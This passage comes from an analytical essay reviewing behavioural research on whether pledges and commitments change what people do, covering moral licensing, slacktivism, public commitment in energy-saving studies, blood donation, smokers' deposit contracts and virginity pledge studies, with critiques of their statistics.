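The first experiment is the hardest to explain by sorting. The students had pledged before chance decided which of them would confirm the pledge with the words "I swear", so the two groups contained the same kinds of people. Sorting therefore can't account for the 25-point difference in the share who kept the pledge. Some of that difference may come from pressure, since students couldn't withdraw at that stage, or from the reminder a week later, which repeated the wording they had confirmed.

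In the third and fourth experiments, sorting could explain much of the increase in the share of pledgers who kept their pledges. When the pledge included "I swear", fewer people pledged and more gave immediately (54% instead of 42% in China, and 39% instead of 27% in the United States). People who kept a pledge fell from 15% to 13% of the whole group in China and from 6% to 4% in the United States, so the whole increase in donors came from people who gave immediately. Li and colleagues suggest that the phrase made both pledging and refusing feel harder, which would push undecided people toward giving immediately.

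No group in these experiments received only an immediate request, so the experiments can't show whether offering even a sworn pledge works better than not offering one. The researchers also contacted every pledger again a week later. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, most of the pledges in the Danish collection went unfulfilled when the charity didn't follow up.

### When others acknowledge an intention

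The best-known evidence that pledges take the place of action is *When Intentions Go Public*, a 2009 paper by Peter Gollwitzer, Paschal Sheeran and colleagues. It builds on the idea that people who want to become something, such as a lawyer, look for signs that they are on the way. Studying is one such sign, and having other people know about their plans may be another. A student whose plans others have acknowledged may therefore feel less need to study.

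In one of the four experiments, law students stated how strongly they intended to make good use of their legal training. The experimenter acknowledged some students' answers and ignored others, and the acknowledged students then spent less time working on legal cases. In another experiment, students' behavior over the following week differed in a similar way. The effect appeared only among students who were strongly committed to the identity, and in a final experiment, acknowledgment made students feel closer to having achieved it.

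This tests whether pledges replace action more directly than a low rate of kept pledges does, because acknowledgment was assigned at random. It also suggests that publicity does the most harm to the most committed people, which would be bad for campaigns. But the four experiments had fewer than 200 participants in total, and their results apply to intentions that support an identity the person still wants to acquire. The law students also told an experimenter that they intended to study without promising anything, so they lacked the reason to act that a pledger has after making a promise to someone.

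Acknowledging an intention doesn't reliably weaken it. The thank-you note in San Diego also acknowledged an intention, and it raised giving. The result may have differed because the note came from people the pledger would meet again in a week, or because few participants wanted to become "a donor" in the way a law student wants to become a lawyer.

### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the broader hypothesis that a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterward. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), students who had just had the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a man would suit a job better than a woman. If a pledge counts as a good deed, it might similarly make people feel entitled not to act.

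The evidence for moral licensing has weakened under closer examination. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. When Kuper and Bott (2019) adjusted those results for publication bias, the effect fell to 0.18 with one method and to −0.05, effectively zero, with another. As with the climate studies discussed earlier, the estimate depends on assumptions about which results researchers never published.

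Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce a finding that people who write about their own good qualities become less generous, and failed each time. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) also failed in three attempts to reproduce a finding that people cheat more after buying environmentally friendly products. A meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues (2025) found larger licensing effects when someone was explicitly observing the participants. If that result holds up, public pledges carry more risk of licensing than private ones. A small licensing effect is plausible, but too uncertain to assume in any particular pledge campaign. Most of the studies also involved something participants had already done, not something they had promised to do.

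### Online pledges and slacktivism

Critics use the word slacktivism for online support that requires no sacrifice and leads to nothing. *From slacktivism to activism* cites an online campaign for Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, that almost 6.4 million users liked or shared but that led to only 30 donations. In the paper's survey of 301 American internet users, 59% said they had probably or definitely been slacktivists in the previous six months.

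Such figures are little help in judging whether token support replaces real help. Someone who clicks a Like button may never have considered donating, in which case the charity lost no donation. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) tested this better in the experiments reported in *The Nature of Slacktivism*. People who had shown token support in public, for example by wearing a free pin, were less likely to help later than people who had shown it privately. But they helped about as much as people who had shown no support at all, so public support didn't reduce later help.

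One reply to the critics is that organizations can design better online pledges. In the petition experiment described earlier, students who signed with a cursor later offered an average of 1.82 suggestions for improving participant recruitment, while those who clicked a Like button offered 0.77. People in the survey blamed slacktivism mainly on a lack of accountability, so the researchers asked signers to add the initials of someone important to them, hoping the signers would feel as if that person were watching.

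They tested the new design on students who had signed up with a university volunteer center. All of the students pledged to attend their shifts until the end of the semester, and the researchers randomly assigned how each one signed. They sent no reminders. Three months later, timecards for 132 volunteers showed that those who had clicked Like had worked an average of 7.29 hours over the semester, compared with 8.12 for those who had typed their own initials and 9.09 for those who had added someone else's.

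The result is less certain than it looks. The new design's advantage is statistically significant in the models in *From slacktivism to activism*, but a simple comparison of averages is inconclusive. With about 44 volunteers per group and a standard deviation of about 5 hours, the 1.8-hour advantage over the Like button has a confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 4.0 hours, which includes zero. The analysis also left out eight volunteers who quit. More importantly, every volunteer pledged. The experiment can compare ways of signing, but volunteers who signed nothing might have worked just as many hours as those who used the new design.

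### When pledging lowers performance

Some experiments report that people who pledge do worse. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutan and colleagues (2018) in which both private and public pledges reduced donations when people knew how much money they would have. Wright, Arora and Wright (2024), in *I Promise to Work Hard*, tested pledges in a setting closer to everyday life, an introductory economics course. They asked all 180 students to state the grade they expected, and asked a randomly assigned group to also choose a target grade, promise a number of study hours and sign a pledge to their instructor. The students who pledged scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on tests and were 15 percentage points less likely to pass.

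This result supports the claim that pledges can backfire, but the reason may not be that pledgers enjoyed credit too early. About 53% of the students pledged to work toward an A or A-minus in a course where fewer than 20% usually get one. Wright and colleagues suggest that these overambitious targets may have caused part of the harm by discouraging students who fell behind. The trial also combined the pledge with goal-setting, so it can't separate their effects. The German study agreement, which raised graduation rates, had students commit to the recommended exam schedule rather than a target grade.

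### Telling sorting from replacement

The most informative test would randomly assign people to two groups and compare how much each group does in total. One group could pledge, and the other would get the same request and reminders without a pledge. The totals should match if pledges only reveal existing intentions, but the group that can pledge should do less if pledges replace action. The vote-pledge trials come close to this design, and turnout was higher among pledgers, which neither skeptical view predicts. Researchers would need to measure harmful side effects separately, such as lower contraceptive use among virginity pledgers.

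It also helps to know who stops acting, because replacement can only reduce action among people who would otherwise have acted. Researchers should therefore look for losses among people with a strong record, such as regular donors. Under pure sorting, these people should keep donating as much, and the broken promises should come from people who rarely gave before.

A further test would publicly praise a random half of the people who pledge. If early credit is the problem, those praised should be less likely to follow through. The praise would have to come without a reminder or any prospect of meeting the same people again, since either could prompt action and hide the effect of the credit. Pledgers would also need to report how close they feel to their goal, because discouragement can reduce action too, as it may have done among the economics students.

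A trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in donors from 30% to 27%, but the San Diego experiment had 512 in all. With a drop of that size, a charity would lose one gift in ten, and none of the donation experiments described here could reliably have detected it.

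## The view that pledges need onlookers or penalties

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can commit themselves by changing the options they will have later. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat. Schelling also imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, buying the house for $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet has good reason to think he won't pay more than $16,000.

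Signing a pledge does not by itself remove an option, as burning a bridge does, or attach a penalty to one, as the bet does. A donor who has pledged to give $1,000 next year can still keep the money, and breaking the pledge has no consequences for her unless she feels guilty, other people think less of her, or she has agreed to a penalty.

Suppose a person who breaks her pledge feels guilt equivalent to losing g dollars, forfeits d dollars, and, with probability p, is found out and loses standing worth r dollars to her. She breaks the pledge if doing so saves her more than g + pr + d. If her standing is worth $3,000 to her but there is only a 10% chance that anyone will notice, her expected loss of standing from breaking a $1,000 pledge is just $300. People who think pledges need onlookers or penalties believe that g is usually small. If they are right, public pledges should work better than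 private ones, especially when the audience learns what the pledger did, and the effect should fade once the audience or the penalty is gone.

Guilt helps people keep promises, since the hotel guests and the players in the promise games described earlier often kept their word when they had no reason to fear getting caught. But onlookers and money may matter more when keeping a promise means giving up a lot.

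### Public and private promises

The classic experiment on publicity tested judgments rather than promises. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) asked students to judge the lengths of lines and then exposed them to other people's wrong answers. Some students had first written their judgments on a pad and wiped it clean, some had written them on a sheet that they signed and expected to hand in, and some had written nothing. Those who had written nothing gave way to the group most often, those who had used the pad did so less often, and those who had signed a sheet did so least. Writing something down therefore seems to have some effect even without an audience. But the students only had to stick to an answer they had just given, which is much easier than keeping a promise for months when it requires sacrifice.

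Michael Pallak and his colleagues made a similar comparison in people's homes. *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation* (Shippee and Gregory, 1982) describes the first experiment, which Pallak and Cummings published in 1976. Homeowners volunteered for an energy-saving program, and the researchers told a randomly chosen group of them that the local newspaper would print their names when the program ended. This group used less natural gas and electricity than both the volunteers who had committed privately and a control group. Both groups of volunteers had committed to saving energy, so the difference between them measures what publicity added to the commitment.

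A later report covers two such studies in Iowa. In one, researchers explained ways to save energy during 20-minute home visits, according to *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City*, a summary on CBSM, a website about behavior-change campaigns. After a month, the public commitment had cut energy use by 10–20%, while the private one had made no significant difference. CBSM's *Commitment and Energy Conservation* instead says that energy use rose more slowly in the public-commitment group than in the other groups, so some of these households may not have cut their use at all. Of 212 homeowners, only seven refused an interview and three refused to sign a release form, so the results don't apply only to unusually keen volunteers.

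The researchers never published the homeowners' names. They told the homeowners that the study was over and that nobody would learn of their commitment, but meter readings showed that the difference in energy use lasted through the rest of the year. If fear of embarrassment had been the only reason to save energy, the savings should have stopped.

A supporter of the commitment and consistency hypothesis would say that the homeowners had come to see themselves as people who save energy. But they may also have made one-time changes, such as turning down the water heater or sealing a drafty window, that keep saving energy without further effort. The Iowa result suggests that people sometimes need an audience to start a change but not to maintain it. It is much weaker evidence that a donor would keep giving up another $1,000 every year without an audience.

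Publicity may also have worked by making people watch their meters. The National Academies' *Individuals and Households as Energy Users* describes how Pallak's group asked 17 Iowa homeowners to note their appliance use twice a day and read their electric meters weekly. After a month, they were using 13% less electricity than 16 control households, and the savings lasted for almost a year. The description mentions no publicity. If keeping a log can save about as much energy as a promised newspaper notice, the notice may have mattered mainly because it made people notice their energy use.

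With samples this small, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The National Academies chapter notes that families of the same size in identical homes can differ in energy use by a factor of two or more. If the standard deviation between households is 30% of average use, a measured saving of 13%, with 17 households in one group and 16 in the other, would have a confidence interval from about −8% to 34%. Researchers can narrow that range by comparing each household with its own earlier bills, but a few unusual homes could still produce much of the difference between groups. Publication bias may also have inflated that difference. The Iowa studies are reasonable evidence that publicity can strengthen a promise, but a poor basis for predicting by how much.

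### When publicity is too strong

Shippee and Gregory tested whether stronger publicity works better. They recruited 23 small businesses in Jackson, Michigan, and gave each one an energy audit and advice on saving energy. One group received no publicity. For a second group, they bought full-page newspaper advertisements that thanked the firms by name for taking part. A third group's advertisements also showed how much energy each firm had saved, so readers could see which firms had failed.

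Weather-adjusted natural gas use fell by 30% from the year before in the firms that the advertisements only thanked. It rose by 1% in the firms whose results appeared in the newspaper and by 15% in the firms with no publicity. Electricity use didn't differ significantly between the groups. If pledges work as a tax, publishing the results should have worked best, because it raised both the chance of exposure and the embarrassment of failing.

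Some owners whose results were published said they felt trapped, and many said they had quit trying when their early efforts failed. Publishing people's results may backfire when those results are hard to control, because someone who expects to look bad anyway has less reason to keep trying. These owners also believed they had saved more energy than owners who were only thanked believed they had, although the gas bills suggested the opposite. Self-reports alone could therefore have made the stronger publicity look more effective.

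But this experiment was tiny. Seven of the 23 firms dropped out of the analysis, mostly because their bills included the owners' homes, which left only five or six firms per group. With groups that small, a change at one firm, such as a new oven at a bakery, could alter the outcome. The experiment is a reason to doubt that more exposure always helps, but weak evidence that naming people works better than publishing their results.

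### Strangers, friends and blood donors

Meyer and Tripodi's blood-donation experiment is a larger and more recent test of publicity. Meyer and Tripodi randomly varied how 614 visitors to a government office in Bonn, Germany, could sign up. Some answered privately on a tablet, while others told an interviewer their decision aloud, where other visitors could hear. They also randomly varied whether the blood would go to the German Red Cross, which doesn't pay donors, or to a commercial blood bank that paid 20 euros.

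About 22% pledged in private and 26% in public, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meyer and Tripodi could rule out an effect larger than 11 percentage points. But the type of audience may have mattered. After adjustment for personal characteristics, speaking aloud raised pledging by about 18 points among people who had come with friends or family, but only about 1 point among those who had come alone. This difference came mainly from pledges to the Red Cross, perhaps because giving blood for money looks less generous.

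That pattern fits the idea that people care more about impressing those they know, but the evidence is only suggestive. Without the adjustment, the difference between the two groups was 12 points and not statistically significant. The researchers also didn't choose who brought company, and people who visit a government office with relatives may differ from those who go alone.

The experiment can't show whether publicity helps people keep a pledge, because almost nobody kept one. Of 141 pledgers whom the researchers could match to donation records, one gave blood in the following two months, as did four of the 455 people who had declined to pledge. Meyer and Tripodi suggest that strangers in a waiting room had little influence because they couldn't hold anyone to account later. In the notation above, p was close to zero. The Iowa homeowners, by contrast, expected the newspaper to name them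 and report the study's results after the program ended.

The delay probably mattered too. Meyer and Tripodi cite a study by Stutzer and colleagues (2011) in which about 54% of people who pledged to give blood the same day did so. The participants were students, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between 54% and less than 1% is large. A blood bank might get more donations by putting a donation room next door than by finding a bigger audience for its pledges.

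Other experiments also suggest that onlookers have more influence on what people promise than on what they do. Exley and Naecker (2016), whom Meyer and Tripodi cite, found that people were more likely to commit to attending a workshop when others could observe the choice, but no more likely to attend. Goette and Tripodi found, in an initial study and two replications, that simply asking people to give blood worked at least as well as also offering them public recognition. Their survey of blood donors suggests this is because public recognition can make a generous act look like showing off, which makes it less appealing to people who would have given anyway.

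An organization that holds its signing ceremony in public may therefore collect more pledges without getting more action. Publicity is more likely to help if people whose opinion the pledger values can see whether she kept her promise when it falls due, and if keeping it is within her control.

### When most people pledge

Other people can also influence a pledge by making their own. Economists study this with public-goods games, in which each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot. Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes all their money, each ends up with $20. But each dollar returns only 50 cents to the player who gives it, so a player who keeps her $10 while the others contribute theirs ends up with $25.

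In *Pledges and how social influence shapes their effectiveness* (2022), players in such a game were asked in different ways whether they would pledge to contribute the amount that was best for the group. Players who knew that most of the others had pledged were likely to pledge too. The experimenters could build that majority by using players' earlier behavior to choose the order in which to ask them. A campaigner could do something similar by approaching the keenest people first and then telling everyone else how many have signed.

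The players also changed their behavior after they pledged, including those who had previously shown little concern for the group. This is evidence against the view that pledges only sort cooperative people from selfish ones. It also suggests that promises people make by joining a majority aren't always empty.

However, learning that most others have pledged both puts pressure on a player and gives her reason to expect them to contribute, and many people will contribute if others do. She might therefore have given more after seeing the majority's pledges even if she hadn't pledged herself. The best test would add a group of players who see that most others have pledged but can't pledge themselves. If they contribute as much as players who saw this and pledged, the others' pledges explain the increase.

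Whether people believe the majority's pledges also matters. Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, consider the evidence that pledges increase cooperation inconclusive. Their experiment varied what players knew about how trustworthy the pledgers were. If most people pledge and then visibly break their word, a growing list of signatures could make others less willing to act. One study of virginity pledges in schools found that the share of people who pledge can matter outside the laboratory too.

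### Smokers who put down a deposit

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tests more directly whether pledges need a penalty, by putting smokers' own money at stake. The study covered 2,000 smokers on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. A local bank offered some of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. At the end, clients took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave their savings to charity.

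Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed it, or about 11%. They had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add more. By six months, the average signer had about 550 pesos at stake, roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as six months' worth of cigarettes.

Most of them still lost their money. At six months, 29 of the 83 passed the test, so 35% kept their pledge. The successful clients had saved about four times as much as the others on average, but this doesn't show that a larger deposit makes people quit, because smokers who were succeeding had more reason to keep adding money than those who had given up.

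The bank tried to test everyone again at twelve months, when no deposits were left to lose. It gave people only a day or two of warning, so they had less chance to pass by quitting briefly. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom between 9% and 15% passed. The range depends mainly on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. The lowest figure comes from counting all of them as smokers, and its interval runs from about 0 to 7 points.

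This persistence is hard to explain if a penalty works only while in force. But smokers who go six months without cigarettes have got through withdrawal, so staying off them becomes easier. Giving doesn't get easier in the same way after a donor's first year. One woman who had quit smoking told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist temptation. She relapsed soon after the one-year mark, when the money was no longer at stake.

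Even the smallest estimate is too large to have come entirely from the contract's effect on those who signed. At twelve months, 21 of the 83 signers passed. Since 781 people were offered the contract, the signers could have added at most 2.7 points to the pass rate, even if none of them would have quit otherwise. The rest of the gain must come from chance or from people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. In the largest part of the trial, 10.7% of the people who declined it passed, compared with 8.5% of the control group.

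Most clients also got a weekly visit from a bank employee who collected their deposits and could have noticed if they smelled of smoke, so the trial can't separate the effect of the deposit from the effect of the visits. As the paper discloses, Karlan was also president of stickK.com, a company offering online commitment contracts. The random assignment and urine tests limit how much that interest could have affected the result, but the interest is a good reason to want independent replications.

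### Stronger penalties and fewer signers

A penalty has to be large enough to motivate people, but they may refuse to accept a large one. A smoker who thinks he has a 40% chance of failing to quit would expect to lose $4 on a $10 stake, which he may accept for the extra motivation. He would expect to lose $200 on a $500 stake, and he may refuse it even though it would give him a better chance of quitting. Similarly, if an organization makes a giving pledge legally enforceable, some people may refuse to sign it.

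Low take-up greatly limited the smoking contract's overall effect. About 25% of the smokers who signed passed at twelve months. If they would otherwise have quit at the control group's rate of about 9%, the contract's effect on them was 16 points. Because only 11% signed, the contract would have raised the average among everyone offered it by about 1.7 points. In the German trial described earlier, 89% of the students offered a nonbinding study agreement signed it. If a promise without a deposit attracted that share of smokers, it would need to raise quitting among signers by only 2 points to have the same overall effect.

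The effect on signers may be smaller than 16 points, because they were keener to quit from the start. Before hearing about the contract, 74% of them said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined it. They were also less likely to smell of cigarettes. Yet three-quarters of the signers failed the twelve-month test, so even a willingness to risk money is a poor predictor of quitting.

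The bank tested only one contract, so the trial doesn't show how many more people would have signed a milder one. Acceptance also depends on more than how binding a commitment is. Giné and colleagues cite a study in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. In the first town of the smokers' trial, some smokers were randomly chosen to be offered weekly deposit collection. About 22% of them signed, compared with 4% of those who would have had to take their deposits to a branch. The visits exposed clients to more scrutiny but also saved them a trip, and the convenience seems to have mattered more.

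## Virginity pledges compared with similar teenagers who did not pledge

A virginity pledge is a promise not to have sex before marriage. Breaking it usually carries no penalty, and a 15-year-old who makes one may have to keep it for ten years or more. The pledges grew out of a movement that the Southern Baptist Church sponsored from 1993. Teenagers pledged at rallies, in youth groups and online, and many met other pledgers in local clubs. By 1995, 13% of American adolescents said they had pledged (Rosenbaum 2009, *Patient Teenagers?*). In a national survey from 2006 to 2010, 12% of women and 7% of men under 25 reported a pledge (Paik and colleagues 2016, *Broken Promises*).

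The American government's spending on programs that promote abstinence rose from $73 million in 2001 to $204 million in 2008. Rosenbaum says the government considered a program successful if many participants pledged, whatever they did afterward. The evidence on whether pledges work comes from comparing teenagers who chose to pledge with teenagers who didn't, and the estimated effect has shrunk as those comparisons have improved.

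### The first national estimate

The first major study, Bearman and Brückner's *Promising the Future* (2001), used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), which gave questionnaires to more than 90,000 students in grades 7 to 12. Interviewers then visited about 20,700 teenagers at home in 1995 and returned to about 14,800 of them in 1996. Teenagers heard the sensitive questions through earphones and typed their answers into a laptop, so neither parents nor interviewers knew what they had answered.

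In the raw data, non-black girls who had pledged had sex for the first time 38 months later than those who hadn't. Part of that gap exists because teenagers who have already had sex rarely pledge. When Bearman and Brückner looked only at girls who were still virgins at the first interview, the gap fell to 15 months. For non-black boys, it was 20 months. The news outlet Youth Today reported the often-quoted delay of about 18 months from a later study by the same researchers; the figure does not appear in this paper.

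Bearman and Brückner then used regression to estimate the effect of pledging while holding constant age, religiosity, grades, family type, dating history and other traits that predict when teenagers first have sex. They estimated that pledging cut the rate of first sex by 34% among 5,679 non-black teenagers, with an interval from 17% to 48%. The rate is the chance that someone who is still a virgin has sex in a given month. If 3 in 100 non-pledgers had sex for the first time in some month, about 2 in 100 similar pledgers would. The researchers concluded that "the pledge effect is not a selection effect."

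They found no effect among 997 black teenagers, but warned against concluding much from that. Many black teenagers in the survey had had sex before the first interview, so the ones left in the analysis were unusual.

The estimated effect also varied with age. Pledgers' rate of first sex was 21% lower than non-pledgers' between ages 12½ and 15½, 51% lower between 15½ and 17½, and 28% lower after that. Only the 51% reduction was clearly different from zero, but the estimates for the youngest and oldest teenagers were too imprecise to rule out a reduction of a third.

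This analysis has two weaknesses. Many of the teenagers had pledged before the first interview, so the researchers measured traits such as religiosity after the pledge and could not tell whether the pledge had changed those traits. The analysis also left out everyone who had already had sex, so it included only pledgers who had kept their promise up to that point. Bearman and Brückner argue that this exclusion probably made the effect look smaller, because it also removed the non-pledgers who started earliest.

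### Some pledgers, but not too many

Bearman and Brückner found that the pledge's effect depended on the kind of school and on how many students there had pledged. They classed a school as closed if at least 83% of its students' opposite-sex friendships and romances were with other students at the school, and as open if the share was lower. In open schools, the pledge had no effect on a teenager who was the only pledger, but its effect grew as more schoolmates of the same sex pledged. In closed schools, the effect was large for a lone pledger and shrank as more students pledged.

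The published coefficients imply roughly the following differences between pledgers and non-pledgers at the same school.

| Schoolmates of the same sex who had pledged | Pledgers' rate of first sex in open schools | Pledgers' rate of first sex in closed schools |
|---|---|---|
| None | No difference | 61% lower |
| 10% | 18% lower | 48% lower |
| 20% | 33% lower | 31% lower |
| 30% | 45% lower | 8% lower |

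Bearman and Brückner explain this by calling the pledge movement an identity movement, one that gives teenagers a sense of who they are and a group of people like them. In their view, pledgers need enough fellow pledgers to form a group, but if nearly everyone pledges, being a pledger no longer sets anyone apart. If they are right, the pledge works only while pledgers are a minority, and a policy of getting every student to pledge would make it stop working.

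This differs from the public-goods games described earlier, but players in those games gained from each other's contributions, while a teenager gains nothing comparable when her classmates abstain. Early recruitment looks similar in the two settings, however. In the schools, each additional 1% of pledgers raised a student's chance of pledging by about 1%, until roughly 40% had pledged.

A simpler possible explanation is selection. Students who pledge when few others do may be exceptionally determined, but where pledging is normal, many will sign because their friends did, and the average pledger will be less committed. The journal's reviewers raised this objection, and Bearman and Brückner replied that selection can't explain why the effect weakened as pledging spread in closed schools but not in others. They also found no other feature of closed schools, such as size, that accounted for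 the pattern.

Their reply is reasonable, but the evidence for the pattern itself is thin. Only 14 schools had 30% or more pledgers, and the eight closed schools among them had just 85 pledgers in the analysis. When the researchers didn't separate open from closed schools, the share of pledgers made no significant difference. Separating them improved the model's fit (p = 0.04), but that is weak support for such a complicated pattern. The idea that pledges work best for a visible minority is plausible, but this evidence is too weak to justify setting a target for the number of signatures.

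### Matching 289 pledgers

Rosenbaum used the same survey but compared pledgers only with teenagers who had resembled them before pledging. She started with 3,440 people who took part in all three rounds of interviews and who, in 1995, were at least 15 and had never had sex or taken a pledge. In 1996, 289 of them said they had pledged, so the survey had recorded their beliefs and habits before they pledged.

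The two groups already differed a great deal before the pledge. Among future pledgers, 64% went to church at least weekly, compared with 36% of the others, and 64% expected to feel guilty if they had sex, compared with 44%. Future pledgers also had less experience of kissing and touching, more religious parents and more negative views of birth control.

To build the comparison group, Rosenbaum first required an exact match on anticipated guilt and on weekly attendance at church or a youth group. She then estimated each person's chance of pledging from their other answers and looked for the three non-pledgers closest to each pledger. In judging closeness, she paid particular attention to four summary measures, which covered religious involvement, the parents' religiosity, attitudes to birth control and physical development. One non-pledger could match several pledgers, so the 867 matches came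 from 645 people.

Rosenbaum checked that the pledgers and matched non-pledgers were similar before she compared any outcomes. None of 128 traits differed significantly between the groups, although chance alone would produce about six such differences. For instance, 64% of pledgers and 62% of matched non-pledgers went to church weekly. Checking similarity first matters because a researcher who can see the outcomes while choosing a comparison group can, even unintentionally, choose one that gives the answer she expects.

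Five years after the pledge, when most of them were in their early twenties, the two groups looked much alike.

| Outcome | Pledgers | Matched non-pledgers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever had sex | 72.7% | 76.2% | −3.6 points (−9.6 to 2.4) |
| Unmarried and had had sex | 53.3% | 57.1% | −3.8 points (−10.7 to 3.1) |
| Average age at first sex | 21.2 | 20.7 | 0.5 years (−0.3 to 1.3) |
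| Sexual partners, lifetime | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 (−0.6 to 0.0) |
| Always used a condom in the past year | 23.9% | 34.5% | −10.6 points (−16.1 to −5.1) |

The second row is Rosenbaum's measure of premarital sex. It leaves out people who had sex and then married, so more than 53.3% of the pledgers may have broken their promise.

Rosenbaum concluded that pledgers were no less sexually active than similar teenagers who hadn't pledged. The confidence intervals support a more cautious conclusion, because they include both no effect and a 10-point drop in premarital sex, as well as a delay of more than a year. Given the size of the groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 10 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The estimates lean slightly toward less sex among pledgers, which could reflect a small effect or imperfect matching.

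Rosenbaum's best argument is that most of the likely errors should have made the pledge look effective. Pledgers may still have been more determined than their matches in some way the survey didn't measure, in which case they should have had less sex even if the pledge did nothing. They may also have been more reluctant to admit having sex. Most of them pledged after some teaching about abstinence, so any gap would include the effect of that teaching. She still found no clear difference, so a large effect from the pledge is unlikely.

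Another error had the opposite effect, because some of the non-pledgers had in fact pledged. Anyone who pledged and disowned the pledge before the 1996 interview counted as a non-pledger, and 8.7% of the matched non-pledgers reported a pledge in 2001. This misclassification shrinks the measured effect roughly in proportion to the share of non-pledgers who had pledged. If that share were a fifth, a true difference of 5 points would appear as 4, so the error could help hide a modest effect but not a large one.

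The study is also limited to older teenagers, and it averages over every kind of pledge program, including some that stayed in touch with pledgers and some that may have held only one rally.

### A delay over three years

*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (Martino and colleagues, 2008), a study by the research organization RAND, found that pledges did delay sex. It used a different national survey, which interviewed 12- to 17-year-olds in 2001 and again one and three years later. The researchers too corrected for earlier differences between pledgers and non-pledgers. They gave more weight to non-pledgers who resembled pledgers, rather than discarding those who didn't, and then adjusted for demographic and psychological traits.

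Among virgins with the traits of a likely pledger, they estimated that 42.4% would have sex within three years without a pledge and 33.6% with one. So for every 100 such teenagers who pledged, about nine would put off having sex beyond the three years because of the pledge. (Martino later described 42% and 33% in a newspaper as the shares who had remained virgins, which reverses the published result.)

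The difference of 8.8 points lies inside both of Rosenbaum's intervals for having had sex, so chance alone could explain why one study found an effect and hers didn't. Converting all three studies to the same scale makes them easier to compare, but it requires assuming that pledging lowers the rate of first sex by a constant percentage throughout the follow-up.

| Study | Teenagers at the start | Follow-up | Adjustment | Pledgers' rate of first sex |
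|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearman and Brückner | Grades 7–12 | About 1 year | Regression | 34% lower |
| Martino and colleagues | Ages 12–17 | 3 years | Weighting and regression | About 26% lower |
| Rosenbaum | Ages 15 and over | 5 years after the pledge | Matching | About 10% lower |

The estimate falls both as the adjustment gets stricter and as the follow-up gets longer, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

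In *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), an article in the Providence Journal, Martino explains the disagreement by arguing that pledges work mostly for younger teenagers, whom Rosenbaum left out, and only for a few years. The first claim fits poorly with Bearman and Brückner's results, which showed the strongest effect between ages 15½ and 17½, a range that Rosenbaum's study covered well. But their figures describe when teenagers had sex, not when they pledged, so they don't settle the matter.

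The second reason is more convincing. If the 26% reduction had lasted until Rosenbaum's final interview, about 66% of her pledgers would have had sex, compared with 76% of their matches, a gap just outside her interval. Bearman and Brückner's 34% reduction would have produced a gap of about 15 points, which her data clearly rule out. A reduction that lasted two or three years and then faded would be consistent with all three studies. Bearman and Brückner compare the process to filling two tubs of water that must be full at about the same time, so the one that starts slowly has to fill faster later.

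The studies' methods may still explain part of the difference. Rosenbaum matched teenagers on an unusually long list of attitudes, including how guilty they expected to feel about having sex, all measured before the pledge. Some teenagers in the RAND study had pledged at younger ages, possibly before the first interview. If the study's adjustment missed some of their determination to abstain, its estimate of the pledge's effect would include some of the effect of that determination.

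Pledging probably leads some religious teenagers to delay sex by months, and most or all of the difference disappears by their early twenties. The delay can still matter because, as Martino points out, starting later lowers a teenager's risk of an unintended pregnancy or a sexually transmitted disease. But it falls far short of the abstinence until marriage that the pledge promises.

### Private resolutions

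In a study of Californian adolescents by Bersamin and colleagues (2005), as Rosenbaum summarizes it, teenagers who had personally resolved not to have sex were more likely to abstain, but those who had taken a formal pledge were not. If publicity gave these pledges their force, the formal pledge should have had more effect than the private decision.

The result fits poorly with the idea that an audience makes a commitment binding. It also fits poorly with Bearman and Brückner's view that a pledge gets its power from a community of pledgers, since a private resolution has no such community. Supporters of the commitment and consistency hypothesis could reply that it also requires people to choose freely. A teenager who pledges at a rally with her youth group around her may feel less responsible for the decision than one who reaches it alone.

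Selection explains the result at least as well. A teenager who resolves on her own not to have sex has shown that she cares about abstaining, whereas one who signs a card may only have gone along with her friends. Teenagers who made private resolutions would then abstain more, even if neither kind of promise changed anyone's behavior.

### Pledgers who say they never pledged

Five years after pledging, 82% of Rosenbaum's 289 pledgers said they had never pledged (interval 76% to 88%). Costa and colleagues appear to apply this figure to pledgers who later had sex, but it covers all the pledgers. Rosenbaum suggests that nearly all of them may have regarded the pledge as nonbinding. People who no longer think they made a promise can't be acting to stay consistent with it.

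The 82% figure probably overstates how many people disowned their pledges, because the survey question changed. Interviewers in 1995 and 1996 asked about "a public or written pledge", but in 2001 they asked whether people had ever "signed" one (Brückner and Bearman 2005, *After the promise*). Someone who had promised aloud in church could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

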